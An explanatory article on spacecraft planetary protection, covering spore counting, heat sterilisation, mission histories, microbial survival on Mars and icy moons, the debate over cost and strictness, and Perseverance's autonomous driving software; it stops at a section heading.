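ESA requires 35.4 hours at 125°C to reduce the number of spores ten-thousandfold. Each tenfold reduction should take 30 minutes, or two hours in total, and the first three do, but a few cleanroom bacteria form spores that resist heat far better than the rest. Kazarians and colleagues report that NASA assumes one spore in a thousand is this resistant, or 300 in a population of 300,000. Once heat has reduced the ordinary spores to about 300, the tougher ones could make up half of those left, and killing them takes nearly all the remaining time. This is presumably also why ESA does not let a team add up separate treatments. A thousandfold reduction on each of two days does not count as a millionfold reduction, because the spores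 that survived the first treatment may survive the second.

The figures of 300,000 and 30 come from NASA's two Viking landers, launched in 1975. Technicians took more than 2,000 samples and calculated that a lander carried about 300,000 spores, or 300 per square metre. They then sealed it inside a protective shell and heated it until its coldest point had spent 30 hours at 111.7°C. The figure of 30 is an estimate of how many spores survived.

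Engineers today could not claim so large a reduction from the same treatment. For a 10,000-fold reduction on surfaces at 112°C, ESA's tables require 52.9 hours, and the NASA specification that Kazarians and colleagues reproduce requires 132 hours. For thirty hours, engineers could claim only a thousandfold reduction, which would leave 300 spores. Viking may have done better, because nobody knows how many heat-resistant spores it carried. But by current standards, Viking did not demonstrate the level of cleanliness that the strictest limit now requires.

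### Keeping it clean until launch

Hardware starts picking up microbes again as soon as it leaves the oven. One of the dirtiest steps is the thermal vacuum test, in which engineers pump the air out of a chamber to imitate space. As air leaves and re-enters the equipment, it can carry contaminants from the inside to the outer surfaces.

Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich show how a team can plan for this with an imaginary spacecraft that has 62 square metres of surface and starts with 300 spores per square metre, or 18,600 in total. The planners add 40 per cent for assembly, double the result for the vacuum test and add another 30 per cent for the vibration test, which brings the total to about 67,700. Heat treatment then cuts this a hundredfold, to 677. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich also advise teams to keep about a fifth of the permitted total in reserve for accidents.

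Between tests, technicians protect the hardware with bags, tents and sealed transport containers. Electronics boxes need vents so that air can escape as the rocket climbs. Engineers fit the vents with high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, which let air through but hold spores back. NASA first relied on these filters with Mars Pathfinder in 1996, when it left the central electronics out of the spore count because a filter isolated them.

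The rocket's nose cone, which encloses the spacecraft during launch, needs cleaning too. For the Curiosity rover, technicians reduced the spore count inside the nose cone to 4 per square metre, below the 1,000 allowed. Other parts need less cleaning because they burn up on arrival. ESA treats a piece of debris as sterile if it is heated to 500°C for half a second in the Martian atmosphere.

### Counting the spores

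ESA and NASA use similar tests. ESA's version for small surfaces goes as follows:

1. A technician rubs a moist, sterile swab over 25 square centimetres three times, in a different direction each time, while a colleague records and photographs the spot.
2. The technician breaks the swab head off into a tube of sterile water and keeps it cold. The laboratory processes it within 24 hours.
3. Laboratory staff shake the tube and apply ultrasound to loosen the microbes.
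4. They heat the tube at 80°C for 15 minutes and cool it quickly. Spores survive, while most other microbes die.
5. They spread four-fifths of the water over dishes of nutrient jelly and keep the dishes at 32°C.
6. They count the colonies after 24, 48 and 72 hours. The last count is the result.

A cloth wipe replaces the swab for surfaces of about a square metre or more. Unused swabs and wipes are also processed, to reveal any contamination from the laboratory itself.

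ESA assumes that a swab recovers only 45 per cent of the spores on a surface, and a fifth of the water never reaches a dish, so one colony represents 1 ÷ (0.45 × 0.8), or about 2.8 spores. On a patch of 25 square centimetres, that equals about 1,100 spores per square metre, nearly four times the average allowed on a Mars lander. One swab can't show whether a lander passes, so teams pool the results from many. ESA suggests sampling about 20 per cent of the surface.

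When none of the samples in a group produced colonies, engineers working on NASA's Perseverance rover recorded one spore for the group instead of zero. Cooper, Shirey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mars 2020 Mission Planetary Protection Implementation and Lessons Learned* that this cautious practice could greatly inflate the estimate for a small group, and they recommend a statistical method better suited to very low counts.

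Some hardware can't be sampled, because water can short-circuit electronics or spoil optical coatings, and a swab can't reach inside glue. Engineers instead assume a standard number of spores, such as 130 per cubic centimetre of non-metallic material. These estimates can be very pessimistic. When the Curiosity team tested the batches of paint, adhesive and insulation used on the spacecraft, it found far fewer spores than the standard values.

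Nor do ESA's teams sample hardware after heating it, so the final count depends on the calculated reduction.

### What the dish misses

Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich cite an estimate that the spore test identifies less than 0.1 per cent of the organisms on a spacecraft. It misses microbes that can't tolerate oxygen and many that grow slowly or need little food. Some of these might be better suited to Mars, where there is almost no oxygen, than the bacteria that grow in the test dish.

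Spores are still a sensible way to check whether heat treatment has worked, but they are a weaker guide to which microbes are aboard and whether any could live on Mars.

Genetic methods can help with both because they read DNA directly and don't need a microbe to grow. In one common method, biologists read a single gene that all bacteria have and use it to identify the kinds present. Metagenomics reads all the DNA in a sample, which can show whether a species has genes that help it withstand radiation, salt, cold or drying. The Perseverance team collected 1,122 samples for a genetic inventory. If a future mission finds signs of life, researchers can compare them with this record of what the rover may have brought.

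DNA also remains after a cell dies. Biologists can add a chemical that blocks the DNA of cells with broken membranes, but this fails with salt-loving bacteria. Cleanrooms often contain too little DNA to detect, and the laboratory chemicals may also contain traces of DNA. Copying the DNA to get more of it makes it hard to tell how much of each species was present.

For these reasons ESA still certifies spacecraft with the spore test alone, but it plans to replace most culture tests in the long term. ESA (2026) estimates that 97 per cent of its current methods rely on culture and aims to cut that to 50 per cent by 2030 and 5 per cent by 2050.

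### Five missions compared

| Mission and launch | Approach | Spores |
|---|---|---|
| Viking, 1975 | Heated each lander whole | About 300,000 per lander before heating; an estimated 30 after |
| Phoenix, 2007 | Kept a cleaner robotic arm under a cover until after landing | Stricter limit for the arm than for the rest |
| Curiosity, 2011 | Heated almost 90 per cent of surfaces | 278,000 in total; average of 22 per square metre |
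| Perseverance, 2020 | Cleaned and assembled the sampling system separately | About 373,000 in total, including about 14,700 on the rover |
| Rosalind Franklin, planned for 2028 | Separate ultraclean zone for samples | Limit of 0.03 per square metre in that zone |

After Viking, engineers moved from sterilising a whole lander to protecting the parts that matter most. The arm of NASA's Phoenix lander had to be much cleaner than the rest of the spacecraft because it would dig for ice in the far north of Mars. A cover isolated the arm until after touchdown, so the team could clean everything else to the ordinary standard.

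Perseverance had a higher spore total than Curiosity, although the Perseverance rover itself was well within its allowance of 41,000 spores. The totals also include the hardware that lowered each rover to the ground, and Perseverance's spacecraft had 354 square metres more surface than Curiosity's. Perseverance's team took 14,144 swab and wipe samples, about three times as many as Curiosity's team. Fewer than half came from hardware that counted towards the limits, and most of the others came from rooms and equipment.

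The Perseverance team was strictest with the parts that collect and store rock, because NASA hoped to bring the samples to Earth. Technicians first cleaned these parts to the usual 300 spores per square metre, then used ultrasound in solvents to reduce contamination another hundredfold to a thousandfold. They assembled the parts in an ISO class 5 room, where monitoring had to show less than one colony per 25 square centimetres. They also baked the assemblies that store and dispense the sample tubes at 150°C for 29 hours, which counts as a millionfold reduction. According to JPL's *Biological Cleanliness*, a door on the rover's belly kept the system sealed until after landing. The rover also carries "witness" tubes that record any contamination from Earth inside the system.

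ESA's Rosalind Franklin rover will look for life with its own instruments. Some of its parts must carry no more than 0.03 spores per square metre (300 divided by 10,000). That is about one spore on 33 square metres, too few to confirm with swabs. Technicians handle these parts in a chain of sterile gloveboxes to keep them that clean. They also limit organic residues to between tens and a few hundred nanograms, since chemicals from plastics or dead microbes could mislead the instruments too. Sinibaldi, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *ESA Planetary Protection Updates*, reported in January that the mission was still under design review and that the remaining work included maintenance and refurbishment.

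### Curiosity's drill bits

Curiosity met its spore limits, but shortly before launch it lost its clearance to visit places with ice or water. In Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup*, Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, described the original plan. The rover was to carry three sterile drill bits in a sealed box, open the box on Mars and fit the bits one at a time. Instead, engineers opened the box on Earth, tested the bits for organic contamination and fixed one to the drill. Conley said the request to depart from the plan reached her "very late in the game".

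The engineers opened the box of drill bits because the rover could not have drilled at all if it had failed to fit a bit on Mars, and NASA weighed that risk against the risk of contamination, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists fear Curiosity rover drill bits could contaminate Mars*. They opened it in nearly sterile conditions, so the bits may have picked up very little contamination, but the team could no longer show that the bits met the standard for touching ice.

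The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that Curiosity's original category would have let it explore a region with ice and water, as long as the parts touching the ground were sterile. Conley had the mission reclassified on 1 November 2011, after learning about the box. Kazarians and colleagues confirm that it launched in Category IVa, which excludes special regions. They give the earlier category as IVb in one passage and IVc in another, but only IVc matches the newspaper's description.

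The change did not affect the planned landing site. In an interview with WKNO FM (2012), Conley said that there had been no violation, because a rover in Gale Crater had to be clean but not sterile and nobody expected ice so near the equator. If Curiosity did find ice, however, it would have no sterile drill to examine it with.

Kazarians and colleagues blame the episode partly on how JPL handled its requirements. These often appeared only in planetary protection plans, and the team had too few people to brief every hardware engineer. Starting with the InSight lander, JPL has tracked these requirements alongside a mission's other engineering requirements.

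### Is it too expensive?

Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in *Nature Geoscience* that these "detailed and expensive" precautions were making missions to search for life on Mars "unviable", according to Bionity's *Researchers call for rethinking efforts to prevent interplanetary contamination*.

ESA's estimate of up to about 5 per cent for the Rosalind Franklin mission comes from a study by Silvio Sinibaldi, who works on planetary protection at the agency, and Albert Haldemann. They interviewed mission teams and studied project records (Sinibaldi, 2026, *Testing the hypothesis*).

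They found a similar share for ESA's Mars landers in general, and more than half of it went on facilities and on developing new methods, which later missions can sometimes reuse. For Beagle 2, Europe's first Mars lander, the share may have been 10 to 15 per cent because it needed a new cleanroom. That room later proved too small for the ExoMars rover, and the room's owners closed it. For JUICE, the Jupiter orbiter, the share was well below 1 per cent, and the extra calculations took eight person-months of work.

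These figures are good evidence against the general claim that cleaning makes Mars missions unaffordable. They are harder to check than they should be, because ESA's contracts prevented Sinibaldi and Haldemann from publishing the actual sums. Rosalind Franklin's instruments would also need very clean assembly even without planetary protection rules, so the rules' share of the cost depends on how much of that work an accountant attributes to them.

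The study is less informative about the missions that most concern the critics, because none of ESA's three landers was designed to enter a special region, where the strictest cleaning rules apply and living microbes might be easiest to find. A share of the budget also doesn't include the scientific opportunities a team gives up, such as a visit to an icy site.

Timing also affects the cost. In their handbook, Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich advise teams to consider planetary protection early because of its "high impact" on cost and schedule. A final cost of 5 per cent is compatible with that advice if the teams in the study planned well. A team that discovers late in assembly that a part can't survive the oven may have to redesign it or, as with Curiosity, accept limits on where the spacecraft can go.

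## Could microbes from a spacecraft live on another world?

To establish itself on Mars, a microbe from a spacecraft has to survive, reach a place where life is possible, and multiply. A spore inside a defunct lander may survive for decades without ever reaching such a place. Most of the evidence concerns survival because it is the easiest to test. Biologists can keep spores in a chamber of simulated Martian air for a day and count how many still grow afterwards. Nobody has yet found a habitable place on Mars in which to test growth.

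*Considerations for Reducing Bioburden Requirements* (National Academies, 2021) judges that harmful contamination is most likely to come from microbes that multiply. It does not count microbes frozen and dormant underground as harmful, even if they stay alive for thousands of years. But a drill could pick up a dormant microbe, and scientists could mistake it for a Martian one.

### Survival in sunlight and in shade

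Ultraviolet light is the greatest danger to a microbe on the Martian surface. Mars has almost no ozone, so the short wavelengths called UVC, which Earth's ozone layer absorbs, reach the ground.

In *Bacillus subtilis Spore Resistance to Simulated Mars Surface Conditions*, Cortesão, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) dried spores of a common soil bacterium onto small aluminium plates that stood in for spacecraft metal, with about 500 million spores on each plate. The plates spent 24 hours at about -10°C in thin carbon dioxide, and a lamp supplied Mars-like ultraviolet for eight of those hours. Between 4 and 13 per cent of the ordinary spores exposed to the lamp survived, depending on the strain, compared with 71 to 83 per cent of those shielded by aluminium foil.

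The figures for the unshielded plates are probably too high for a real spacecraft. The spores lay about 25 layers deep, so the top layers shaded those underneath, but a clean lander doesn't carry spores in heaps. The team also tested mutants to find out what protects a spore. Spores without their inner and outer coats were about 1,000 times as sensitive to ultraviolet as normal ones, and spores without the enzyme that repairs the main kind of ultraviolet damage to DNA were about 300 times as sensitive.

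Venkateswaran, La Duc and Horneck (2014), in *Microbial Existence in Controlled Habitats and Their Resistance to Space Conditions*, describe a much longer test. Starting in 2008, a single layer of *Bacillus pumilus* spores, from a strain found in a spacecraft cleanroom, spent about 18 months on a rack outside the International Space Station. Sunlight killed all but about one in ten million of the roughly 11 million spores in the sample, so very few can have survived. In the dark, 10 to 40 per cent survived the vacuum, and 85 to 100 per cent survived in Mars-like air. Sunlight in orbit is harsher than on Mars, where carbon dioxide blocks the very shortest wavelengths.

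Some organisms on a spacecraft may be hardier than bacterial spores. *Does the International Space Station Leak DNA?* (Regberg, Bell and colleagues, 2026) mentions cyanobacteria, lichens and fungi that survived outside the station, in some cases for 500 days or more. Fungi are also found in the cleanrooms where engineers build Mars rovers. In *Survival of NASA-cleanroom microbial isolates under simulated space and Martian conditions*, Chander, Burr and colleagues (2026) began with 27 fungal strains from the Perseverance rover's assembly buildings. Five minutes of simulated Martian sunlight killed most of the strains they put in their Mars chamber, but about one in a thousand spores of the fungus *Aspergillus calidoustus* survived 24 hours of it. None survived when the team combined the ultraviolet light with Martian air and a temperature of -60°C, close to the planet's average.

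The same fungus withstood heat well, with about 0.1 per cent of its spores surviving two hours at 125°C. Chander and colleagues argue that agencies should stop relying on bacterial spores alone to judge cleanliness. This is a fair criticism of how agencies measure contamination, but the study is weaker evidence against heat sterilization, because its longest heat test lasted three hours and ESA requires 35.4 hours at 125°C for a ten-thousandfold reduction.

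In *Estimating the Forward Contamination of Mars with a Microbial Survival Model*, Bischof, Moores and colleagues (2025) used laboratory results on *Bacillus subtilis* to estimate microbial survival at 14 spacecraft landing and crash sites. They calculated that the number of living spores on surfaces facing the sky fell ten-thousandfold in under two hours of sunlight. After a day it had fallen by a factor of 10²⁰, which would leave none on any real spacecraft. In *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces*, Schuerger, Schwendner and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that conditions in low Mars orbit can sterilise the outside of a spacecraft within a few Martian days.

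Inside a lander there is no sunlight, and microbes die mainly from low pressure. How quickly they die depends on the temperature.

| Temperature of the part | Time on Mars | Estimated reduction in living spores |
|---|---|---|
| 40°C | A few Martian days | A trillionfold |
| -40°C | One Martian year | A hundredfold |
| Below -63°C | More than 25 Martian years (about 47 Earth years) | A trillionfold |

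By this estimate, only three Soviet craft from the early 1970s have been on Mars long enough for low pressure alone to sterilise their interiors. Bischof and colleagues conclude that living microbes from Earth are probably on Mars now, inside cold hardware or under soil that shields them from the Sun. They write in the later journal article, quoted in Universe Today's *How Long Could Earth Microbes Live on Mars?*, that small numbers "might persist for several decades". In York University's *York-designed tool predicts how microbes from Earth suvive on Mars*, Bischof says policymakers should consider this when deciding how sterile a spacecraft must be at launch.

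Microbes can survive far longer in Martian soil than on the open surface, where the National Academies committee assumed they live for one or two Martian days. In the top ten centimetres of soil, the main threat is cosmic radiation, which kills slowly. The committee estimated that *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium famous for withstanding radiation, would take about half a million years to receive a fatal dose if it stayed dry and frozen. Michael Daly of the Uniformed Services University led experiments on dry, frozen bacteria. Based on his results, Northwestern University warned in *Ancient bacteria might lurk beneath Mars surface* (2022) that astronauts and space tourists could accidentally contaminate Mars.

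### How far do spores spread?

A surviving microbe still has to leave the spacecraft. *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* (Cowing, November 2026) summarises a study that modelled one way this could happen. The researchers assumed that a landing throws 100 living spores to a height of 100 metres, that the spores then settle, and that a later mission collects a sample covering about two square centimetres of ground. They then calculated the chance that the sample contains one of the spores.

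| Wind | Distance from the lander | Chance of finding one spore in a sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within 10 metres | At most about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 20 metres downwind | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 500 metres downwind | 1 in 20 million |
| 10 metres per second | 7,000 metres downwind | At most about 1 in a billion |

The chance is zero for a rover that drives at right angles to the wind, unless vibrations from its sampling arm shake more spores loose. The researchers conclude that spores scattered this way are very unlikely to cause a false positive.

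The study makes the cautious assumption that no spore ever dies, although sunlight would kill most exposed ones within hours. Its assumptions about the numbers of spores and samples are less cautious. A landing that released 10,000 spores would make these small probabilities about a hundred times larger, and a rover that takes dozens of samples has dozens of chances to pick one up. The study also covers only a single release at landing and the purity of samples. It doesn't estimate the chance that a spore blows into a special region, where even one might matter.

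Wind can carry living microbes on Earth. Scientific American describes an experiment in Chile's Atacama Desert in which Armando Azua-Bustos and his team set out dishes along two routes inland from the coast, 30 and 40 miles long. Living bacteria and fungi landed in dishes on both. The Atacama is a poor model for Mars in one respect, though, because Earth's ozone layer protects microbes there from UVC. Martian dust might provide some shelter. According to *Utilizing Martian samples for future planetary exploration*, dust storms there can lift grains up to 8 micrometres across. A *Bacillus subtilis* spore is only about 1 micrometre long, so in theory the wind could carry small clumps of spores, with the outer ones shading the rest.

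A rover that drives into a special region carries microbes there without help from the wind and keeps some of them out of the sunlight on the way.

### Why the limits are -28°C and 0.5

COSPAR assumes that no Earth microbe can multiply below -28°C or below a water activity of 0.5. Water activity measures how much of the water in a substance is available to living things. Pure water has a value of 1, and a solution saturated with table salt is at about 0.75. Most bacteria stop growing at about 0.9, because salt or sugar holds the remaining water too tightly for them to use.

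This limit, like the temperature limit with its ten-degree margin, is deliberately stricter than the record. When experts set it, the driest known growth was at about 0.6, in fungi that can live on very sugary food. The margins allow for organisms that nobody has found or tested yet. COSPAR treats a place as one where Earth life might multiply only if it passes both limits at the same time, which is difficult on Mars. The ground can warm above freezing around midday, but the air is then extremely dry. At night the air near the ground becomes more humid, but the temperature falls far below -28°C.

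A microbe needs more than warmth and water. The National Academies committee noted that the Martian atmosphere contains too little oxygen for any known microbe that depends on it. Other microbes live without oxygen, and some build their cells from carbon dioxide, which is plentiful on Mars. They would still need a source of energy, such as sunlight or chemicals in the rock. COSPAR leaves these other needs out of its definition of a special region, which makes the definition more cautious.

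### Testing microbes that people mean to send

Most of the microbes on a lander are unidentified, so nobody can test whether they would grow on Mars, though engineers can test a particular species they want to take. Some hope to use bacteria in closed tanks on Mars to make plastics, fuel or food. They don't aim to seed the planet with life, but a leak could have that effect.

*A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (Pedersen, Hicks and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to approve such species, called PRIM ("Propagation Restricted, Inert on Mars"). Pedersen, Hicks and their colleagues all work at Pioneer Labs, a California organisation that engineered the two strains they tested, so they have an interest in a result that clears the strains for flight. They do not plan to submit the paper to a journal. Five outside scientists commented during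 the work but did not review the final draft and were not asked to endorse its conclusions.

The method applies one Martian hardship at a time to a huge number of cells, in conditions that are otherwise comfortable. If none of *N* cells multiplies, a statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the chance of any one cell doing so is below 3 ÷ *N*. For the strain based on *Cupriavidus necator*, a soil bacterium, the calculation went like this:

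1. The team left about 250 billion cells without food for 69 days at 30°C. None appeared to multiply, so the chance per cell was below 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹.
2. The team kept about 20 trillion cells in a glycerol solution with a water activity of 0.685 for 56 days. None multiplied or even survived, which put the chance below 1.5 × 10⁻¹³.
3. Multiplying the two gave 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴, the supposed chance that a single cell would grow on Mars.
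4. At that chance, a mission could spill up to 5.6 × 10¹⁹ cells and stay within the limit of 1 in 10,000. A 1,000-litre tank would hold about 10¹⁷ cells, or 560 times fewer.

The other strain, based on *Pseudomonas putida*, gave a similar result. The team also tested both strains at -20°C and a water activity of 0.667. Neither strain grew in 55 days, although up to 0.9 per cent of one strain's cells were still alive at the end.

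The experiments are good evidence that these bacteria can't grow in cold, salty Martian brine. The laboratory solutions were wetter than COSPAR's water-activity limit of 0.5, so growth should be even harder in a brine near that limit. The figure of 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴ is much less certain, because it is correct only if starvation and dryness act independently, and the team tested them separately. Pedersen and colleagues reply that published experiments on combined stresses mostly show no interaction or a harsher effect, and that their result for the 1,000-litre tank would hold even with an error of up to 560-fold.

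A bigger difficulty is that Mars may have places unlike either test. Pedersen and colleagues left out films of water a few nanometres thick, which might form briefly and have a water activity close to 1. Bacteria in such a film would have enough usable water, so only the starvation result would still apply. That result alone would justify approving a spill of about 8 million cells, far fewer than a drop from the tank would contain. Even the starvation result may not fully apply, because the team washed its cells before starving them, while a leaking tank would spill nutrients along with the bacteria. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the scenario is wrong in this way would matter far more than the 10⁻²⁴.

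The framework is also of little use yet for astronauts' microbes, because many of them don't grow in a laboratory. Pedersen and colleagues present PRIM as a proposal and invite planetary protection specialists to scrutinise it. Tests by a laboratory with no stake in the strains would help, especially if they combined the stresses and included the spilled nutrients.

### How could material reach an ocean under ice?

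Microbes from a spacecraft seem more likely to grow in the ocean beneath an icy moon's surface than on Mars, but they would have a harder time getting there. These oceans are much warmer than -28°C, and microbes may be able to use most of the water. The surface is too cold for anything to grow, so microbes could grow only if material from the spacecraft got through the ice.

A crash might open a route through the ice by melting a small pit, but the water normally freezes again long before it can drain anywhere. Slow movement within the ice shell could also carry debris down, as warm ice rises from the bottom and colder ice sinks, but something would first have to carry the debris through the stiff layer at the top. A crack or a pocket of melted water might let it in much faster.

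On Ganymede, debris from a crash would take an estimated 7,000 years or more to reach warm ice, under a range of crash conditions. This is a strong argument that a crash would not spoil the next thousand years of research, but it does not rule out the debris arriving later. The microbes might well die on the way, since Jupiter's radiation is severe near the surface.

It is not safe to assume a comparable delay for Europa or Enceladus, because they may have shallow water and vents. On Enceladus, jets of vapour and ice escape from long fractures near the south pole, which suggests that the ocean is connected to the surface. A spacecraft that came down beside such a fracture might leave microbes close to a route into the ocean. Currents could spread any that reached the water, whereas on Mars a habitable patch might be cut off from every other.

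### Is Mars overprotected?

In *Nature Geoscience* in 2013, Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch objected to the cost of planetary protection and also argued that it comes too late to make a difference. Asteroid impacts have thrown rocks from Earth into space for billions of years, and some of those rocks must have landed on Mars, perhaps with living microbes inside. Landers cleaned far less thoroughly than the Viking landers have since carried more microbes there. If Earth life can thrive on Mars, it has probably been doing so for a long time, and if it can't, a few more spores will do no harm.

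People have since made a similar case about natural transfer to more distant worlds. *Earth As A Potential Source Of Life For Europa's Subsurface Ocean* (Cowing, 2026) reports on a paper that discusses whether dust carrying living bacteria from Earth could have reached Europa.

Catharine Conley and John Rummel, who had each served as NASA's planetary protection officer, defended the present level of protection in the same journal that year. The argument resumed in *Astrobiology* in 2017. Fairén, Schulze-Makuch and two colleagues wrote that space agencies were keeping robots out of the places where Martian life was most likely, while planning to send astronauts, who would contaminate the planet far more. They wanted robots to search special regions before people arrived. Rummel and Conley answered that the group had not shown that clean spacecraft were unaffordable, or that sending dirty robots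 now was better than facing contamination by people later. They also thought it risky to rely on DNA to tell Martian life from contamination, especially in a region that the search had contaminated.

Even if Earth life has already reached Mars, it may not have reached every place where it could live. A meteorite lands at random, and its microbes may die without coming near water. If Mars has a few small habitable pockets deep underground, a rover that seeks one out and drills into it is much more dangerous than a meteorite that happens to fall nearby. The earlier landers are not much of a precedent either, because the microbes that Bischof and colleagues expect to be alive are trapped in cold hardware or buried at dry landing sites.

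Even if microbes crossed between Earth and Mars long ago, biologists would have good reason to keep new ones off Mars. A lineage that had evolved there for a billion years would be one of the most valuable discoveries in biology, and fresh contamination could make it harder to recognise. After Daly's experiments, Rummel still warned, in remarks published by the space journalist Leonard David, that hardy Earth microbes could contaminate a landing site and then turn up in a sample brought back from it.

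Fairén and his colleagues have a better argument about timing. If astronauts arrive soon, robots have limited time to study an uncontaminated Mars, and they lose some of it under rules that keep them away from the most promising places. But the existing rules allow a robot with sterile sampling tools to enter a special region, so the argument supports paying for such a mission soon and doesn't justify sending a dirty robot.

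The case for relaxing the rules is stronger in places where nothing is likely to grow. *Less Restrictive 'Bioburden' Rules Would Make Some Mars Missions Simpler* (2021) describes the National Academies committee's 2021 findings on such places. In some areas, the top metre of ground may contain only small, scattered patches of ice or brine. A less thoroughly cleaned spacecraft might be acceptable there, even if it digs down to a metre, as long as it lands a safe distance from openings into the deeper subsurface. This approach is consistent with much of what critics say about the dry surface, and it keeps the strict rules for places where a microbe might multiply. As with the probabilistic approach, the justification holds only while the rover stays inside the permitted area.

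### Could contamination be undone?

The astrobiologist Christopher McKay proposed a different standard in *Science* in 2009, which he called biologically reversible exploration. He accepted that spacecraft would carry some microbes to Mars, but wanted explorers to ensure that later generations could remove them if Mars turned out to have its own life that people wanted to protect or even help flourish.

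Cleaning up the dry surface is more practical than it sounds, because the microbes there are dormant and their number can only fall. A clean-up crew could collect an old lander or break it open to let the sunlight in. It could also dig up the soil around a crash and spread it thinly. If the estimates for sunlit surfaces are roughly right, a few days of exposure would sterilise whatever the light reached.

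The plan would fail wherever the microbes had started to multiply, because the crew would have to find and kill every descendant. It would also be hard to carry out where microbes were deep in frozen ground, since they could stay alive there for thousands of years and a drill hole might be the only trace of how they got there. A crash can scatter fragments over an unmapped area, which could leave contamination that the crew doesn't know about and so can't clean up.

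Sterilising a place doesn't restore it, because sunlight kills a bacterium but may leave behind parts of its DNA and other chemicals that could confuse a later search for life. If native microbes lived in the same soil, spreading it out in the sun would probably kill them too. In an ocean under kilometres of ice, a crew would have no sunlight and no practical way to collect the escaped microbes.

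## How much do spacecraft already decide for themselves?

The software that would have to keep a rover out of special regions already does most of the driving on Mars. People still run every mission. They plan the trajectories and pick the rocks to sample, as Stahl points out in *Exploration on autopilot* (2025). But they do this in advance and leave the spacecraft to handle details that nobody on Earth can see in time.

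### Safe mode and landing

The simplest onboard decisions are reactions to trouble, which engineers call fault protection. Software compares sensor readings with preset limits and runs a preset response when a reading falls outside them. The most drastic response is safe mode, in which a spacecraft shuts down everything it doesn't need, turns its antenna towards Earth and waits for instructions.

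Most responses are smaller. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that compares the rover's tilt with a 25-degree limit eight times a second during a drive.

A preset response can also do damage. When Perseverance's wheels jammed against half-buried rocks in 2023 and early 2024, the rover's preset response closed the brakes on motors that were still turning too fast. Engineers allow each motor only five such events over the mission, and one motor had three within 156 Martian days. The team stopped driving until it found the cause, then changed nine settings so that a gentler response would come first.

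A lander may also have to find safe ground by itself. In 2021 Perseverance photographed Jezero Crater from under its parachute and matched the pictures to a stored map to work out its position. It then steered for the safest spot within reach, using a hazard map that people had prepared from orbital images. China's Chang'e 3 checked for hazards during its descent to the Moon in 2013, hovering about 100 metres up to scan the ground with a laser and then moving to a clear patch.

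DART, a spacecraft that NASA deliberately crashed into the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, steered itself for the entire final phase of its mission, according to Stahl. In all three cases, people chose the destination and the software determined the exact point of arrival.

### How AutoNav drives a rover

Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, makes choices of this kind for hours at a time. Before a long drive, people on Earth mark a series of waypoints on images taken from orbit. They also draw "keep-in" and "keep-out" zones around safe and dangerous ground. The rover then finds its own way from one waypoint to the next. Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, describe how the software does it:

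1. A pair of cameras photographs the ground ahead. The software compares the two views to calculate how far away each point is.
2. It turns these points into a grid of heights, then gives each patch of ground a cost based on its slope, its roughness and the time needed to cross it. A patch that is too steep, or that lies in a keep-out zone, gets an infinite cost. Ground that the cameras haven't yet covered costs more than ground known to be flat.
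3. The software lists the paths the rover could take. The rover can't steer while it is rolling, so each path consists of turns on the spot and arcs of fixed curvature. In the tests by Abcouwer and colleagues, the rover had 14 possible first turns, then 11 possible three-metre arcs, then 11 more, which makes 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths. The software ranks them by cost, including the estimated cost of the rest of the journey.
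4. Starting with the cheapest path, a program called ACE (Approximate Clearance Evaluation) calculates the highest and lowest position that each wheel could take. From these it works out the worst possible tilt, suspension angles and clearance under the rover's belly, and it rejects any path that breaks a limit.
5. The rover drives only the first metre of the best path that passes, or makes the first 30 degrees of a turn. It then takes new pictures and repeats the process.

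ACE must be cautious, but an overcautious check would leave the rover without a route. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) compares ACE with an older, stricter method. Where rocks covered 15 per cent of the ground, the older method found no route. ACE found one, about 12 per cent longer than a straight line, mainly because it lets a rover straddle a rock that its belly will clear.

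Each ACE calculation takes an estimated 10 to 20 thousandths of a second on the rover's computer, so checking all 1,694 paths would take more than three minutes. Abcouwer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which ground ACE would reject, and used its predictions to improve the ranking. ACE still checked every path before the simulated rover drove it. A bad prediction could therefore waste time or lead to a longer route, but ACE would still reject an unsafe path.

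AutoNav's choices can change a route considerably. In 2023 Perseverance drove 759 metres to cross a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, where the straight-line route was 520 metres. Much of the extra distance came from going around rocks too small to appear in orbital images, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023). Planners had drawn the general route but could not have known the rover's exact path. By then, the rover had also driven as far as 699.9 metres without human review.

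### How much of the driving is autonomous?

Published figures for AutoNav's share of the driving differ because they measure different things. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88 per cent of Perseverance's first 17.7 kilometres. The earlier record for autonomous driving was 2.4 kilometres, which the Opportunity rover took 14 years to accumulate. JPL researcher Hiro Ono says in Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* that more than 90 per cent of Perseverance's journey has relied on autonomous driving.

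By September 2024 the rover had driven nearly 30 kilometres, according to the later paper by Verma and colleagues. For 75 per cent of that distance, it mapped the ground and steered around hazards. For another 15 per cent, it mapped the ground but did not use the map to drive. The paper counts both as autonomous, for a total above 90 per cent, but 75 per cent is the better measure of how much of the route the software could choose.

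Perseverance has since driven much further. It covered 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025, its longest drive in one Martian day as of the end of 2025, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). On 11 October 2026, having driven more than 45 kilometres in total, it passed Opportunity's record for the distance driven on another world. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) shows the whole route.

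### Where AutoNav falls short

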